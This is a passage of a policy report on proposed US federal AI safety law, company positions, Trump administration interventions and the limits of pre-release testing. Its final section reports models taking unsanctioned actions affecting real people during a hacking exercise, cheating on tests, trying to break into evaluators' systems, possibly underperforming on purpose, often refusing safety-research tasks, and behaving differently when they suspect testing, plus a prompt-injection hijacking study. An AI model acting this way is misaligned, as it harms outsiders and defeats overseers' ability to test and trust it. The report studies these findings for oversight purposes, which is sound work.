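| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed organizations, plus evaluators inside each company |
| Grounds for blocking | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| What the government can block | Release or use | Release, internal use or training |
| Who decides | A federal court | Officials, through a defined administrative process |
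| State laws | Overrides several kinds | States can go further in most areas |

Both proposals rely on outside evaluation, but they differ on when the government can step in. In the earlier example, a model that can attack power grids sits on its developer's servers 11 weeks before release. Under the October draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent. Under the November outline, officials could stop the company from using the model at all because the risk was unacceptable.

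Anthropic has also changed its position on state laws. In June it said that they should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal (Quartz, 2026). The October draft fits that position, since Anthropic wrote the proposal that would replace the state laws. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now says that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which leaves room for some preemption.

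The most charitable explanation for the change is that Anthropic listened to its critics. A member of Congress could introduce the October draft with few changes, but the November outline only sets out principles, so lawmakers won't know how far Anthropic has moved until its lobbyists offer the November terms as bill text.

Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and he does not think that obeying an AI safety law should protect them from lawsuits. OpenAI, by contrast, supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability in April. But Amodei's standard is negligence, so he has not endorsed the strict liability in Trahan's CLAIM Act. Under a negligence standard, the outside firm whose database an invoice agent corrupted would probably still lose its case.

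### OpenAI's requests

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and required evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*.

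In September, OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Maria Cantwell will probably take over the committee in January, and her framework goes well beyond self-policing, so OpenAI's support for the talks is weak evidence that it would support her bill.

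OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, came out on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the essay gives the government no role and has no waiting period or means of enforcement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants AI laboratories to agree on the limits. Competitors that agree to hold back their products could face antitrust claims, which is one reason to put the limits in law. If OpenAI still wants what it asked Congress for in September, granting that request would provide some of the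 missing enforcement.

According to Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay also suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Downes considered the whole proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a company can train a model to hack much better without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Models have also been better than people at predicting the next word for years, so regulators could not simply set the limit at human level.

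### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers have been less specific about what they want from Congress. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in backing the White House accord of 29 September, but Microsoft was not one of the six. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary.

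Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and needed to build public confidence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. A company that signed the accord may find it harder to argue that outside audits are impossible, but it could still oppose the bills' other main feature, the government's power to stop a model.

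The companies differed more in their response to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2025 Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In 2024 Musk supported a California bill that would have required safety testing, while Google and Meta opposed it. In 2025 Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. These positions predate the break-ins of 2026, but they suggest that Meta is the most likely of the four to fight a testing bill and that Google will care a great deal about preemption.

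### The employees' letter

Company leaders also faced pressure from their own staff. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The employees asked for the ability to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Governments would need tools to do this before they could enforce an agreement, such as a way to check whether a laboratory in another country was complying. The request was international from the start, while most of the bills in Congress cover only what happens under US law.

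Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), followed in September. It described AI as having advanced drastically faster since about the summer. Its plan included coordination with China as the third step. Lifland complained that the November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly, although the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety research needs.

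### What the companies' allies spent in the midterms

People and companies in the industry also funded super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

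Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

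The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 percent of it for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York City's 12th congressional district. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million. Despite Public First's larger spending, Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

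In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost, but so did many other Republicans in a year when Democrats gained seats across the country. The results show that the money could not overcome the national trend, but not that any candidate lost because of taking it.

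Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The spending complicates OpenAI's message to Congress. Brockman signed the essay calling for limits on superintelligence, but he had also helped fund a network that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, as Stan (2026) described in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

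### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics have long accused large AI developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Critics usually argue that big companies want expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with them.

The arithmetic behind the charge is correct. If audits and paperwork cost $25 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a company that earns $50 million and about 0.1 percent of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. But whether a small company would bear that cost depends on which companies the law covers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years have to pay for annual audits. Compliance costs of $75 million over the same period would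 be at most 7.5 percent of their AI spending, which is a real burden but would hardly keep a start-up out of the market.

Anthropic has supported such exemptions. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for sparing start-ups and smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Amodei's November plan would put evaluators inside "all frontier AI companies", so its effect on smaller developers would depend on how Congress defines a frontier company.

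The definition of "significantly greater capabilities" also matters for the 60-to-90-day wait. If it means greater than those of any other model in the industry, the rule would mainly delay the leaders, including Anthropic, and let rivals catch up. If it means greater than those of the company's own previous model, a smaller laboratory that made a large advance would also have to wait, even if its new model were still less capable than Anthropic's.

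Two parts of Anthropic's program fit the charge better. Amodei wants to limit China's access to chips, through tighter export controls and a ban on remote access to data centers, and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Distillation helps Chinese companies offer cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's. After Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models, some AI researchers suspected that Anthropic really wanted Washington to ban Chinese open-weight models. These measures also have a serious security argument behind them, since a lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful. But they would help Anthropic's business whether or not that argument is right.

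Capability thresholds could also favor Anthropic, because its large safety team would make it easier to satisfy an agency. A limit on computing power would restrict every large developer, regardless of reputation.

The October draft fits a different kind of regulatory capture, in which companies seek weak rules for themselves. Cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would burden small rivals less than the FRONTIER Act would, and would also make it easier for Anthropic to keep a disputed model on the market.

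Anthropic points to its sacrifices as evidence of good faith. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, but that the postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though other factors could have moved the price. A stronger test of good faith would be for Anthropic to support a bill, such as the SAFE AI Act, that gives the government power over Anthropic's releases without first requiring a court's approval.

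## The case against new federal rules, and what the Trump administration does instead

Donald Trump and many Republicans in Congress oppose mandatory rules for AI developers. But in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of another. The executive branch already influences which models reach the public, so a new law could restrain or expand that influence.

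### The argument against mandatory rules

Trump's main argument is that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. On 21 May 2026 he dropped an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the draft. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the proposed government review of new models from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

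How much a rule slows American companies depends on what it delays. If a developer finishes four models a year and has to wait 30 days before releasing each one, it can keep working during the wait, so every model reaches customers only a month late. If the wait also applies to internal use, and each model helps to build the next, the delays add up and the fourth model could be four months late. The argument about losing the lead is therefore stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which requires tests before internal use, than against the MONITOR Act, which requires a license only for release.

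The same argument also applies to the administration's own actions. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that Trump's limits on the release and export of frontier models threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, is more worried about political power. It argues that a White House that vets models before release can hold up a developer's revenue and demand concessions. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what the model can say, as in China, where the government decides which AI products people can use. This is a better objection than the one about speed, because it holds even if advanced models are dangerous and the United States is far ahead. It also applies to presidents of either party.

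Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Dario Amodei's plan applies at least as well to the administration's own process. Under the June order, federal agencies design the review process "with AI developers", and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order mentions no other group. The largest companies may prefer informal dealings with the White House to a detailed law if they are confident of their access.

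Some free-market analysts would accept a federal law on certain terms. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, supports the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't write into law technical standards that would soon be outdated. His concern applies only partly to the SAFE AI Act, because the government would set that bill's standards and could revise them without a new act of Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wants a national framework but said there would be "no compromise" unless Maria Cantwell agreed to override state rules for frontier models, Hashim and Irwin reported.

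### Republicans who want some rules

Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". According to Hashim and Irwin, he also partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A deal on that bill appeared to be a long way off.

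Other Republicans have sponsored or cosponsored legislation: Nathaniel Moran (the bills on incident reports and kill switches), Jay Obernolte (the July FRONTIER Act), and Celeste Maloy (the SAFE AI Act).

These Republicans mostly favor emergency powers, or reports after something has gone wrong. A kill switch doesn't require a company to get permission before releasing a model, so Guthrie can support one and still oppose licensing. Maloy has gone further by supporting government tests before release.

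### Permission to publish open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so others can run and change the model. These developers have particular reason to fear the new bills because they might need federal permission to publish and might have to pay for harm caused by something other people built from their work.

The December draft of the SAFE AI Act partly justifies the first fear, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce block a frontier model's release. Officials would have good reason to be stricter with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. But the draft covers only frontier models, so a university or start-up could publish a smaller model without permission.

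The fear of liability is harder to settle. Suppose one company publishes a frontier model, and another removes its safeguards and uses it to build an agent that breaks into a hospital's records. If the draft's liability clause treats the altered model as the first company's, that company would be liable for an agent it had never seen and could not switch off. If it doesn't, a company could avoid liability for a dangerous model by publishing it and letting others make small changes.

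The AI LEAD Act's rule for companies that substantially modify an AI system suggests a compromise. Congress could apply it to open-weight models and keep the original developer responsible for dangers the model had before anyone modified it.

Open-weight developers may also have a constitutional defense. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the government violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by requiring a license to publish encryption source code. The full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Unlike source code, which programmers read, a file of weights is meaningless to a human reader. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Thorlin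 (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows what such protections could look like. The Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, had to go to court itself. A bill that let officials hold back a model's weights indefinitely would be much easier to challenge than one that set a short deadline and required a prompt hearing.

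American rules on publishing AI models would not remove Chinese open-weight models from the internet. If Congress made it slow or risky to publish models in the United States, some users would switch to the Chinese ones, which no US evaluator would have tested before release.

### The June order on early access

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a process for the government to see powerful models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

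The 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe this as a review before public release. The order does not define these partners or limit how long they can have a model to themselves. Just Security observed that a model might therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely if its developer agreed.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, though it could fall under any of the three Democratic testing bills.

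The order has little legal force over companies. It cites no particular statute, and the process is voluntary. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory version, because a president cannot create a licensing system without a basis in an act of Congress. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to the section itself, so officials can still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

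The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August and kept it private. According to Fortune (2026), it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with a government briefing said neither term had been clearly defined. Smaller and open-source laboratories worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

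On 9 September, 28 organizations, including the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the administration's AI testing framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some details but wanted to see the standards and the structure of the process. They wrote that Congress also needed this information to turn safeguards into law. The administration was still refusing to release the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

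There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer that knew them in advance could train its model to look weak on them. That does not justify hiding which models the process covers. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

### How Commerce took two models offline

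On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not identify foreign users that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

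According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround reportedly let users get help finding unknown security flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too.

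On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter telling Anthropic that a license was "no longer required". Both models were available again by 1 July.

Unlike the June order, the letter was binding. Willful violations of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. But its legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule applies only to certain countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

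It is also unclear whether a foreigner who uses an AI model over the internet has received an export, because the user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

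Commerce could reply that people with access to a model can copy much of its ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing ordinary software an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to an AI model one.

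An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the requirement a week later, which let it argue that the case was moot.

The government acted so quickly that other agencies had little time to review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that they had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that nobody had explained why only Anthropic's models were treated this way. The suspicion is unproven, and outsiders could not check it because the letter was secret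 and no reasons were published.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

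Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. In his view, no single step creates a license, but the administration now sets the standards for new models, influences who gets them first, and decides when the public can have them. He argues that companies volunteer because they saw what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, sets out what the secret framework leaves unclear.

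People on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, called the June order an involuntary licensing system in practice.

The argument is convincing for June and July, when Anthropic faced an actual license requirement for 18 days and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited release and the reported approval. It is less certain that the administration has a lasting system. Under a normal licensing law, developers know that releasing a product without a license is illegal. A developer that ignored a request today would not know whether to expect an export-control letter or nothing. That uncertainty may make companies more obedient than a clear rule would, but it gives them no standard to meet. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result as case-by-case intervention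 without clear rules.

The companies complained about the uncertainty, and in July the administration was considering a more formal arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal (2026). The new body would have vetted models with help from the industry and reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal securities law requires most of them to join. An AI regulator would probably need a similar law to discipline developers that refused to join.

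### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump instead created a task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations and public-interest groups as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The group's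 leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not name a penalty.

In early December the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies that had signed its September accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

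Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise misled people in a way that mattered to them, and a case based on a missed board meeting would be weak.

| Measure | What the government seeks | Legal basis | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
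| Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | Access to covered models for up to 30 days | Presidential order that cites no particular statute | No penalty in the order |
| Letter to Anthropic (12 to 30 June) | A license for use by any foreign person | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | Fines or prison |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 (26 June) | Vetted partners get the model first | Request to the company | Unknown |
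| SI Force deadlines (December) | Auditors, internal teams and standards | Voluntary accord | No stated penalty |

### What a law would change

All three testing bills would add to the president's power, because a law that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model would apply to every user and to use inside the company. Export controls concern foreigners, and the June letter cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in time. A developer that learns to do so could keep serving Americans after a similar letter.

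A law could also restrain how officials use that power. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, Lutnick would have had to make a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic would normally have had a chance to fix the problem first. The models might not have come back sooner, because a provisional order can last 45 days and the actual shutdown lasted 18. But the company would have known the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and could have challenged both.

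Companies' access to the courts would probably change most. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency actions. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or went far beyond its powers, but it is much harder to win by showing that its reasoning was poor. The July FRONTIER Act would let a company appeal an emergency order to a federal court in Washington.

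However, the administration might be able to avoid those protections, because the July bill's exclusive procedure covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would benefit, and Commerce could argue that this is a different ground. Unless Congress closed the gap, an official could avoid the bill's hearing requirement by acting under a law that doesn't have one.

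Conner proposes requiring disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". This rule would limit executive power even if Congress gave the government no new authority to test models, so it might appeal to Republicans who oppose the rest of the Democratic program.

The MONITOR Act is more open to political abuse than a bill limited to emergencies, because the government could stop a model by doing nothing. An administration that disliked a company could leave its application unanswered while approving a rival's. Congress could set a deadline after which a model counts as approved, but then a slow agency would let dangerous models through. It would be better to let the company ask a court to order a decision within days.

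Conner also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An order that expires by itself is a stronger safeguard because the government must justify renewing it.

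## Whether outside testing would catch a dangerous model

All three testing bills depend on outsiders being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If a test misses a danger, the Secretary of Commerce has no reason to act, and customers may trust the model more because it passed.

Evaluators run two kinds of tests. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when asked, such as break into a network. Alignment evaluations measure whether it does harmful things nobody asked for. Capability evaluations are much more reliable, but the break-ins of 2026 showed that Congress needs alignment evaluations too.

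### Can tests measure the dangers named in the bills?

Hacking is the easiest danger to measure, because an attack on a practice network either works or fails. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break into systems and retrieve hidden data. The model succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI also simulated a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

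A month later, a newer version captured the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These results show that the danger is real, but they are a poor guide to its size. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six could be luck. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that AISI also could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The practice networks had no active defenders. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have the much harder task of estimating the chance of a real attack causing more than $1 billion in damage.

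The exercises also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Abilities that double every 4.7 months grow almost sixfold in a year, so a test that Congress wrote into law would soon be too easy.

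CAISI has shown that tests can rank models by how well they resist misuse. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. But such scores depend heavily on the testers' effort. In an experiment published in January 2025, CAISI's predecessor tried to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it was reading. The best existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, and a new one the testers devised worked 81 percent of the time. A verifier that used only the standard attacks would have concluded that the agent was fairly safe.

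Weapons are harder to test for, because nobody can responsibly let a model help build one. Evaluators measure related knowledge and skills instead. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology.

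An AI model that gives expert answers may not enable a beginner to do the laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Current models are much stronger and might help more. Still, the trial measured the kind of help the July FRONTIER Act covers, which is help that people could not get from public sources. The trial took eight weeks, longer than the 30 days of early access in Trump's June order.

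Testing for loss of control requires alignment evaluations, which AISI describes as "still nascent". In one such evaluation, AISI simulates an AI company, has a model work there as a coding assistant on safety research, and checks whether it sabotages the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models, although two often refused safety-related tasks.

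A favorable alignment result can be badly misleading, as happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic had assessed the model as better behaved than other developers' models and most earlier Claude models, while warning that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. In the July incident, AISI ran it 43 times in a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of those runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). After this and its other incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

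Misbehavior in nine of 43 runs is hard to overlook. But if a model misbehaved in only one run out of 1,000, an evaluator who ran it 100 times would have a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs. A popular agent could easily do that many tasks in an hour.

### Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

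Running a test more times does not help if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI published evidence on this on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model that considers this possibility may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless, so the finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. But the finding makes a passing result less informative, because a dangerous model that behaves well only when observed would also pass.

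Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models would misbehave in use. A test that catches 90 of them and passes every safe model leaves 10 dangerous models among the 910 that pass, or about 1 percent. If most of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 10, then 90 of the 990 passing models are dangerous, or about 9 percent. The risk was 10 percent before the test, so a pass lowers the regulator's estimate by only about 1 percentage point.

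A failing result is still useful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it suspects a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could cite that stated suspicion to dismiss almost any failure.

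Improved test results are harder to interpret. An Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognized they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator comparing two versions of a model would have the same difficulty.

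Researchers can partly address this by examining a model's internal workings as well as its words. Anthropic did this with transcripts of its own audits and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior. OpenAI also acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

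Models can distort capability tests as well. AISI has caught models cheating to get a higher score and regards its count as a minimum. In one case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. A model could also score low on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported in January, before the current models existed, that AISI had found some models could do this when told to but had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously.

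The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main method of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, watching how they behave in use and renewing their authorization repeatedly. This is a problem for the MONITOR Act if approval before release is its main check. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could keep reviewing a company's records after release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that risks now also appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. This finding supports the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use.

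Congress can't assume that monitoring a model in use will catch whatever the tests miss. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Who pays the testers, and what they can see

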